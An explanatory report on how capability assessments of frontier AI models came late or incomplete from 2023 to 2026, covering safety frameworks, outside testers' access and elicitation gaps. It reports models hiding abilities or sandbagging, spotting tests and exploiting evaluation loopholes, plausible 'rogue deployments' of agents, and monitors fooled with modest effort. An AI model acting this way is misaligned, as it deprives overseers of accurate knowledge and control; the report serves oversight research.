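# How often capability assessments of frontier AI models came late or incomplete, 2023 to 2026

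## What is a developer's early-warning system meant to catch, and when is it late?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Since 2023 the companies that build these models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have published plans for detecting when a new model can do something very dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems on its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve companies that had such a plan at the time.

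Under these plans, a company names a dangerous ability and sets a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of that ability that would call for stronger protection. It tests each new model against the threshold and promises to have the protection ready before a model crosses it. The security and misuse protections that go with a threshold make up a safeguard level. They might include controls against theft of the model, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring of users. A capability assessment is a judgement, based on tests and expert opinion, about whether a model has reached the threshold. If the assessment wrongly places a model below the threshold, the company does not know that the stronger protection is needed.

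Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety rules largely by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can do the same, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global. Developers therefore need warning before an accident happens, and for now they get it mostly from tests.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm. It reaches the Critical threshold when it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

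| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the finding and exploiting of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal alone |
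| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

When a model reaches High capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it, and must protect it from theft during development. For High capability in self-improvement, only the security controls are required. At Critical, safeguards are also required during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It did not define that standard in April 2025 because it expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical.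 It had still not made that revision in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra.

Testing at OpenAI has two tiers. Every covered model first goes through automated tests, and for each test OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence. This evidence can include laboratory studies, attacks on the model by human experts, or work by third-party evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI commits to using third-party evaluators only where it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and then only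 "when available and feasible". The panel makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. The public mostly sees only the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

A test's result depends on which version of the model the testers had and how hard they tried to bring out its abilities. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and it may differ from the version the company releases. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. Often it means building a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do with better elicitation. Testers can narrow the gap but cannot show that it is zero, so OpenAI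 treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

### Anthropic's safety levels and the rewrite of 2026

Anthropic's plan dates from September 2023, and its later history shows how hard it is to keep a threshold precise. The first version tied levels of capability to numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in some detail and left ASL-4 and beyond largely blank. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by citing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

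Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar plan. It uses the term "critical capability level" for any threshold at which it plans a response. These levels do not correspond to OpenAI's Critical level.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0. It had found that models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them, which Anthropic (2026) called a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that a novice could use the model to produce a weapon, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Where it was unsure,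 the company applied the stronger safeguards anyway, a step called a precautionary raise, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This protected users, but Anthropic found that its uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies or governments to act.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July text, keeps thresholds but changes what follows from reaching one. The four thresholds are help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, help with novel ones, AI systems in positions where they could commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. None is specifically for hacking. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it will do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendation is to make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow, whereas earlier editions listed required controls.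 ASL numbers remain only as labels for protections already in use. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

There is a good case for the change, because a yes-or-no threshold is no more reliable than its test, and Anthropic's tests had stopped giving yes-or-no answers. But the change makes lateness harder to prove, because an outsider can in principle check whether a listed control was working on a given day but can hardly check when an argument became strong. The promise to delay has also narrowed. It now applies where Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, or where its competitors all have strong protections and Anthropic does not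 yet match them. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

Loose wording is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve plans of 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Anthropic's plan scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The plans qualify their most important actions, including pauses, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". This has begun to matter legally because California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own plan, and it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

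### Four dates for every capability

Since the promises are vague, it helps to judge assessments by four dates for each capability. The arrival date is the day a model inside the company first has the capability. The measurement date is the day someone first gets a usable result showing it. The safeguard date is the day suitable protections are working, and the release date is the day outsiders can first use the model.

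Take an invented case. A model in training becomes able to automate break-ins on 1 March. Testers discover this on 20 March, filters and monitoring are working by 10 April, and the model goes on sale on 15 April. If the danger lies in misuse by customers, the system has done its job. Now move the discovery to 1 May. Customers have had the capability for 16 days before the company knows of it, and the assessment is plainly late. But it is also late if the discovery falls on 14 April, because the safeguards take three weeks to build and only a day remains. An assessment is late, then, when its result comes too close to the deadline, or too long after it, for safeguards to be ready in time. (The warning margin puts a number on this: the time from a usable alarm to possible harm, less the time needed to respond.)

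For some dangers, an assessment is due well before release. A model that can attack computer systems may do damage during its own training or testing, so the 19 days between 1 March and 20 March in the invented case are already a period of exposure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, and the company extended its safeguards across the training process. By September it wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) continued, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers only initial guidelines, and the framework is unfinished. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment.

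No one can test a capability before it exists, so a company whose deadline is the date a capability arrives has to forecast from earlier checkpoints and weaker models, and leave room for error. Stelling and colleagues argue for this reason that thresholds should include safety margins. Anthropic's first policy had one, a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation could not support a precise number. That was probably true, but without knowing how large its margin should be, a developer cannot say how much warning it will get.

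An assessment is incomplete when part of the measuring is still undone at the deadline, so the model is released before that part is measured. For example, testers may have seen only an early checkpoint, lacked time to build a decent scaffold, or left one of the fields unexamined. Trying to avoid late assessments can make them less complete. Anthropic at first reassessed its models after every three months' worth of accumulated improvements. It lengthened the interval to six months in 2024 because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

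A mistaken assessment is on time and complete but wrong. The developer rates a model below a threshold, and later work shows that the model was above it at the time, or the developer rates a model above a threshold it had not reached. Raising a rating as a precaution does not count as a mistake if it turns out to be unnecessary, because the developer claimed only that it could not rule the capability out.

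This scheme is hard to apply because nobody directly observes the date a capability arrives. Investigators can at best retest saved checkpoints. The date can even fall after release, since a customer may write a new scaffold that gives an old model an ability it never showed before. If competent testers could have built that scaffold before launch, the original assessment was mistaken. If they could not, the assessment was reasonable when the developer made it but has since gone out of date, and it is fairer to judge the developer on how soon it noticed. OpenAI commits to watching for new elicitation techniques and reassessing "as needed". People can disagree about how much effort counts as competent, and in some real cases the answer will determine whether the assessment was mistaken or became outdated.

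### Knowing, containing and behaving

If a developer correctly rates a model High and a user gets past the filters it installed, only the safeguards have failed. A safeguard failure is easy to confuse with an assessment failure because the rating determines the safeguards. A model rated too low will also have too little protection, and a breach may be the first visible sign of the error. The difference is whether the developer correctly understood the model's abilities just before the breach.

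Bad behaviour concerns what a model tends to do, which is a separate question from what it can do. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its checks before release had failed to stop a harmful tendency, but nobody had underestimated the model's abilities, and no capability threshold was involved. OpenAI revised its framework that same month and left even political persuasion to other policies, judging that it did not fit the criteria for severe harm.

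### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

When outsiders find that a model can do something its developer had ruled out, they publish the finding and journalists repeat it. When a test correctly finds nothing alarming, the result is a line in a system card that few people read. A miss that nobody has discovered leaves no record. Assessments look worse than they are because their successes get little attention, but undiscovered misses make them look better. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger, so dividing the known failures by the number of releases would give a figure without much meaning.

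There are practical reasons to think some misses go undiscovered. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. In the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already named, which leaves nobody assigned to find a dangerous ability outside the listed fields.

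The sample also skews towards companies that publish long, frank accounts of their testing, because critics can find more errors in these than in the accounts of companies that publish little. It skews towards older models too, since outside users have had three years to find abilities that testing missed in a model released in 2023, but only a few weeks for one released in the autumn of 2026.

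## How much time and access have outside testers had before launch?

Many developers also let third-party evaluators test a model before release, because a company that has underestimated its own model may not notice the mistake. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three limits on what these evaluators can find: how much time they have, how much of the model they can access, and how much the developer tells them about it. Testing time ranges from more than 20 business days to less than a week, and some evaluators get no access until the model is on sale.

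Evaluators often get only black-box access. They send the model questions or tasks and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave each possible word. With white-box access, evaluators can see all of the internal workings and can also retrain the model to see what it could do with further training. Some evaluators also get a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, however harmful. Without it, they may struggle to tell whether a model is refusing to help with a virus or is unable to.

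### Six months for GPT-4, then days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, and released it on 14 March 2023. It eventually engaged more than 50 experts, in fields that included cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they tested early versions with few safeguards and later versions whose safeguards were still in development. The Financial Times later reported that testing lasted six months. One tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing.

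The whole programme lasted six months, however, and individual testers may have had much less time. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI called this test preliminary, and its conclusion was only that GPT-4 probably could not do so yet. OpenAI left custom fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and image abilities out of its account of the risks. It ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, although it had tested similar versions earlier.

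OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) names many outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults. METR also evaluated the model, in partnership with OpenAI, but its report is dated 7 August in the list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Customers therefore had the model for twelve weeks before they could read METR's findings, though a late report doesn't prove that the testing was late. METR has since published several of its reports on launch day, including those on o3 and GPT-5.

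In September 2024 METR had about ten days with o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first models to reason at length before answering. It did no better than the best public model METR had tested. But METR could not confidently put an upper bound on its abilities, partly because the model's scores were still rising as METR improved the scaffold.

The full o1 followed on 5 December, after a joint test by the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that they had a "limited period of access". They ran a practice set of tasks, checked the results for faults that were limiting the model's performance, and adjusted their prompts and software. Then they ran the full tests, found that some faults remained, returned to the practice set, and ran everything again. The version they received lacked some of the safeguards planned for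 release, and it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes worked around the tool and formatting problems, but warned that a version better tuned for tools might score higher. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, which could make the model look weaker than it was.

The hacking results show how little testers could conclude from such a test, because o1 did better than, worse than or the same as the models already on sale, depending on the challenges. The US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 public competition challenges, and it solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the British institute's set of 47 challenges, o1 solved 79% at the "technical non-expert" level, where the best comparison model solved 90%. At the next level up, both solved 46%. The institutes shared their first findings with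 OpenAI before launch, but told readers not to treat them as a verdict on whether o1 was safe to release. They wrote that testers would need more time, more resources, more varied scaffolds and observation of the model in real use to reach clearer conclusions.

### What the Financial Times reported in April 2025

OpenAI cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to a Financial Times investigation that Chivers (2025) summarized for Semafor on 11 April 2025 in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. Some testers had less than a week, and one called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed two more complaints from the investigation. The first was that OpenAI had promised specialized tests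 for misuse, such as making biological weapons, but had run them only on older and weaker models. Such tests require custom data, fine-tuning and outside experts. The second was that OpenAI had testers work on checkpoints instead of finished models, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed out that no agreed standard required fine-tuning, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

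Automation only partly answers the criticism, because it mainly shortens the running of tests that already exist. It does less to speed up examining what went wrong and rebuilding the set-up around the model, which took up the two institutes' time with o1. Outsiders also mostly have to take the developer's word for how close a checkpoint is to the final product, since Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often cannot verify what they learn about a model.

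OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, five days after the article, and rated both below High in all three fields of its framework. According to the system card (OpenAI, 2025), METR had tested earlier checkpoints of the two models for 15 days and had seen a subset of the company's internal test results. The US and British institutes also had early access. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had tested the models in "a relatively short time" and with simple scaffolds only. METR expected more effort to bring higher scores. Even so, it found that the models were more capable than any other public model and had exceeded its own projection of the trend, so a short test could still reveal a reason for concern. METR could not rule out that the models were hiding abilities. It also considered that testing a model after training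 has finished supports only limited assurances about safety.

*OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* reproduces a correction explaining that METR did not mean it had been given less time for o3 than for o1, which is how some readers took its remark. METR's testing time did not decline steadily. It had about ten days for o1-preview, one week with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, which it reported on in February 2025, and 15 days for o3. The Financial Times was right about the contrast with GPT-4, but METR's testing periods were already short by September 2024, seven months before the article.

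Like OpenAI, Anthropic has given outside testers little time before launch. In 2025, it gave Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

### GPT-5 and the terms of access

METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its launch on 7 August 2025, and this time OpenAI supplied all the key background information METR asked for. METR could read the model's reasoning in some of the tests. It also had another AI model check 789 runs for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and that check found no clear evidence. METR asked OpenAI for written assurances about matters METR could not test. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not trained the model in ways that would lead the model to hide its reasoning, and that it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the results.

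With this material, METR was willing to give an upper bound. According to OpenAI's summary in the GPT-5 system card, METR thought it unlikely that the model could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, sabotage AI development, or spread and sustain itself outside human control. METR expected these conclusions to hold even after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) attributes the added confidence to the review of the model's reasoning and the written assurances. The assurances were OpenAI's own statements, though, and the conclusion is weaker if any of them was wrong.

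OpenAI gave other evaluators of GPT-5 different kinds of access. Apollo Research could read the model's internal reasoning, but OpenAI limited how fast it could do so. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, received a helpful-only version labelled 26 July, twelve days before launch. This version completed tasks that the public model refused outright, so SecureBio could see much more clearly what the model was able to do.

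OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes three kinds of outside testing. Some outsiders run their own tests, some review OpenAI's methods, and some are specialists who try the model on work from their own field and judge how much it helps. OpenAI chose a review of its methods for gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download and retrain. It had retrained gpt-oss itself to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. Few outside groups could have repeated that work, so OpenAI showed outside reviewers its methods and results over several weeks and changed the process after their comments. OpenAI had also invited individual safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 for early access to its next models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* describes this as an addition to formal testing.

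OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the result. METR accepts free access and computing credit but no payment for its assessments. All assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released, anything an assessor learns by using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information. One excerpt exempts findings about versions already on general release. An assessor who found something alarming before a launch would therefore need OpenAI's written permission to warn the public, but might not need it after the model was released.

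Developers have reasons for such limits. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and one that works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and a long test can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these problems with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and secure rooms for reading documents.

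### Deeper access in 2026

For METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual restrictions), the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding scaffold. It also updated its answers to a risk questionnaire and told METR about incidents during internal use. METR still could not produce a time horizon it trusted, because the estimate depended too heavily on how it counted the model's cheating. But it concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

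OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR wrote that it understood the review to cover only confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it praised the evaluation as a step forward.

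METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as they stood in February and March, rather than testing one model at a time. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used those models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

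One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and planning. Such access is rare. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most third-party evaluations still don't reach a developer's live internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes evaluators who mostly work with public-level access and depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess.

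An assessment of a whole company can cover models that may never go on sale, and its schedule does not depend on a launch date. But a developer can release a new model between two assessments, and the first report appeared about seven weeks after the period it covered. METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026 and continued to test single models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It also reviews companies' own risk assessments. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

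Governments have begun to ask for access too. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the federal government could see top models up to 30 days before release. That is twice as long as METR had with o3, but it is a maximum, and the order gives independent evaluators no access. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis in October described the resulting arrangement as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public cannot tell how long government testers get. A 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with its rules on safety frameworks, which is different from measuring what a new model can do.

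| Model or exercise | Time for outside testers | Version and access | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months for the whole programme | Early versions, some with unfinished safeguards | Whether it could copy itself and gather resources ("probably not yet") |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | METR's report came 12 weeks after launch | Outside red teamers and METR took part | The public had no METR findings at launch |
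| o1-preview, September 2024 | About ten days for METR | Access before release | Any upper bound on its abilities |
| o1, December 2024 | "Limited period" for the US and British institutes | Early version with faulty tool use | How it would perform with better tools and more time |
| o3, April 2025 | 15 days for METR | Earlier checkpoints and some internal results | How much better it would do with more effort, and whether it was hiding abilities |
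| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks for METR | Some reasoning traces, background information and written assurances | Whether the assurances were accurate |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR gave no length | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning and internal incidents | A reliable time horizon |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Covered February and March, with no launch deadline | Best internal models at four companies | How long its conclusions would hold |

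### Was time or access the limit?

METR's tests of o3 and GPT-5 are the closest to a fair comparison. METR had only about six more days for GPT-5 but reached a much firmer conclusion, which it attributed largely to the information OpenAI gave it. This suggests that the information mattered more than the extra days, but other differences may also have contributed. GPT-5's results fell on METR's trend line, while o3's had exceeded it, and it is easier to be reassuring about a model that performs as expected. METR also had four more months to improve its methods before testing GPT-5.

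The testers of o1-preview and o1 were still fixing their set-ups when access ended, so longer access would probably have raised the scores and narrowed the uncertainty. It would have helped less with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the tests themselves no longer gave a reliable measurement.

More access has generally led to firmer conclusions, but not always more reassuring ones. METR said the breadth and depth of the Frontier Risk Report let it drop caveats its earlier projects had needed, and it concluded that a small rogue deployment was plausible. Even well-informed evaluators have had to assume that progress will stay roughly on trend. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR projected low risk from a further six months of development, but could not rule out a sudden break from that trend caused by a new algorithm or a very large increase in computing power.

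Outside testing can start too late to address dangers that arise before release, even when testers have a long time. METR noted that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed by the time it received the model, because it was examining risks from theft and from use inside OpenAI. It recommended assessing such risks before or during training, with a margin for further progress.

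## Why can testing miss what a finished model can already do?

Testers always measure a model together with the prompt that sets the task, the scaffold that gives it tools, the computing budget that limits how long it can run, and any extra training they have given it. After release, users can write better prompts, build better scaffolds and pay for longer runs, even if the model itself stays the same. If the developer sells fine-tuning or publishes the model's files, users can also train it further. Each of these changes can widen the elicitation gap.

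In a hypothetical case, a model must find the flaw in a program immediately, without running it, and fails every time. With a debugger (a tool for watching a program as it runs), it succeeds in one attempt out of five. A user who can check each answer and pay for 20 independent attempts has about a 99% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99. A tester who gave the model no debugger would accurately record a score of zero for that setup, even though the model could already do the task with one.

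### What a failed test leaves open

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability when it answers well across a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the ability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Testers can show that a model possesses a capability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but to show that it doesn't, they would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and there are far too many to try.

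A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers had a better chance of succeeding than later users will have. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes testers as substitutes for the people who will use the model. The test puts an upper bound on the risk only if the testers are at least as dangerous as those people. Testers can gain an advantage by using a helpful-only version, by fine-tuning the model on correct answers, which may bring out an ability that no prompt reached, or by giving it a larger computing budget than an attacker would plausibly pay for.

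These advantages can diminish over time. Redwood Research points out that developers may struggle to specify a dangerous enough stand-in if scaffolds or training methods improve radically after release. A company can retest a model and add safeguards if it runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot take back model files it has published.

Good elicitation also takes time. In its guide to testing models for autonomy, METR recommends that testers look for easily fixed failures and correct them during the test. It hopes a small, experienced team could do this within a month, which is longer than METR had for testing o1-preview, o3 or GPT-5.

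### How large was the gap in 2023 and 2024?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure the gains from techniques applied after a model's initial training. These included tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. Because each technique had its own benchmark, they converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

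Toolformer, for example, is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. The fine-tuning therefore improved performance by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computing would have. Most of the techniques studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though some techniques made each answer at least 100 times more expensive.

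Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow. For example, giving a model a calculator helps it with arithmetic but little else. Davidson and colleagues still thought the overall pattern justified a safety buffer below the level of ability considered dangerous.

In March 2024, METR (2024) measured how much further training and better tools could raise GPT-4's success rate on 195 moderately easy tasks in areas such as programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. In a simple scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded at 5% of the tasks after its initial training, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded at 30%. METR put the difference at 26 percentage points before rounding, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, more tools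 and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

METR tentatively concluded that testers should wait until a developer has trained a model to follow instructions and act on its own, and that large gains are hard to get after that. It still expected substantial room for improvement. METR could train the model only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and few of its tasks concerned dangerous abilities. Testers can also accidentally make a model look less capable than it is. When METR ran the same model in two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, it did noticeably worse in both than in METR's simplest scaffold.

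Three months later, a Google project called Naptime produced a much larger gain from the scaffold. Meta had published a set of hacking tests, CyberSecEval 2, and concluded from the low scores that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. In these tests a model saw a program's full text and had to reply with a single input that would make the program fail, with no room to reason or try anything out. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this was unrealistically hard. They let models browse the code, run small programs and use a debugger for up to 16 steps. They also allowed several independent attempts and checked each one automatically.

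On the buffer overflow tests, which involve overfilling a program's memory, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the twentyfold increase Naptime is best known for. Most of the increase came from the Naptime scaffold. The model scored 0.71 in a single attempt with Naptime, but only 0.20 in the best of 20 attempts with Meta's prompt.

On the harder memory tests, the best score rose from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76, but only part of that gain came from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand had also installed a better crash detector and allowed 20 attempts, and with those two changes alone, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.42. They then found that some of the test programs had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 without.

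Sometimes most of the improvement came from one sentence in the prompt. Meta's prompt for the overflow tests did not tell the model to look for a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added this instruction, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, scored about the same over 20 attempts with Naptime as without it. The scaffold helped only models that were good enough to use it, so the gap can widen with each new model even if the scaffold stays the same. Glazunov and Brand warned that poor testing methods could hide a breakthrough, but thought these isolated puzzles were a long way from real security research.

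METR's and Google's results are compatible. METR had less to add because its starting scaffold already let the model take many steps and run commands, all of which Meta had left out.

### How success grows with the computing budget

Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that developers increasingly improve models after initial training, partly by letting them use more computing power to work out an answer. This makes a test's computing budget more important. Testers usually measure that budget in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. In its 2024 study, METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and its agents' success leveled off within that limit.

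In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically gave them for hacking tasks, and gained more from the extra budget than older models did. For the paper, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

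An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which most attackers could afford. Testers pay more because they have to run many tasks several times each. Every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each gain cost twice as much as the one before.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the same was true in other fields. They ran six Claude and GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model had ten runs at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, it received feedback on whether each answer was right. The table compares scores at each benchmark's usual budget with scores at a much larger one, averaged over the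 six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
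| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on the benchmark's own scale) |

The two large gains varied widely from model to model, and the mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets were already high. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

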